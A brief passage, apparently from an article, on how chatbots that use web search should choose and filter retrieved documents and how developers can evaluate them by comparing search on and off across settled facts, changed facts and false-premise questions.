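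The number of documents a chatbot needs depends on the question. For a legal question, the law and one reliable summary may be enough. A disputed medical question needs more, because the chatbot has to check whether independent bodies agree. In both cases, the software should remove irrelevant pages before the model reads them, because the models in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' test performed badly when given unrelated documents.

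Developers can check these choices by asking the same questions with search on and off. They should report the results separately for settled facts, facts that changed before the training cutoff and facts that changed after it. In an overall average, small losses on anatomy could hide a large improvement on new laws. The test should also include questions that contain false assumptions, such as the 12-hour limit for norethindrone, and questions on which official pages are wrong.
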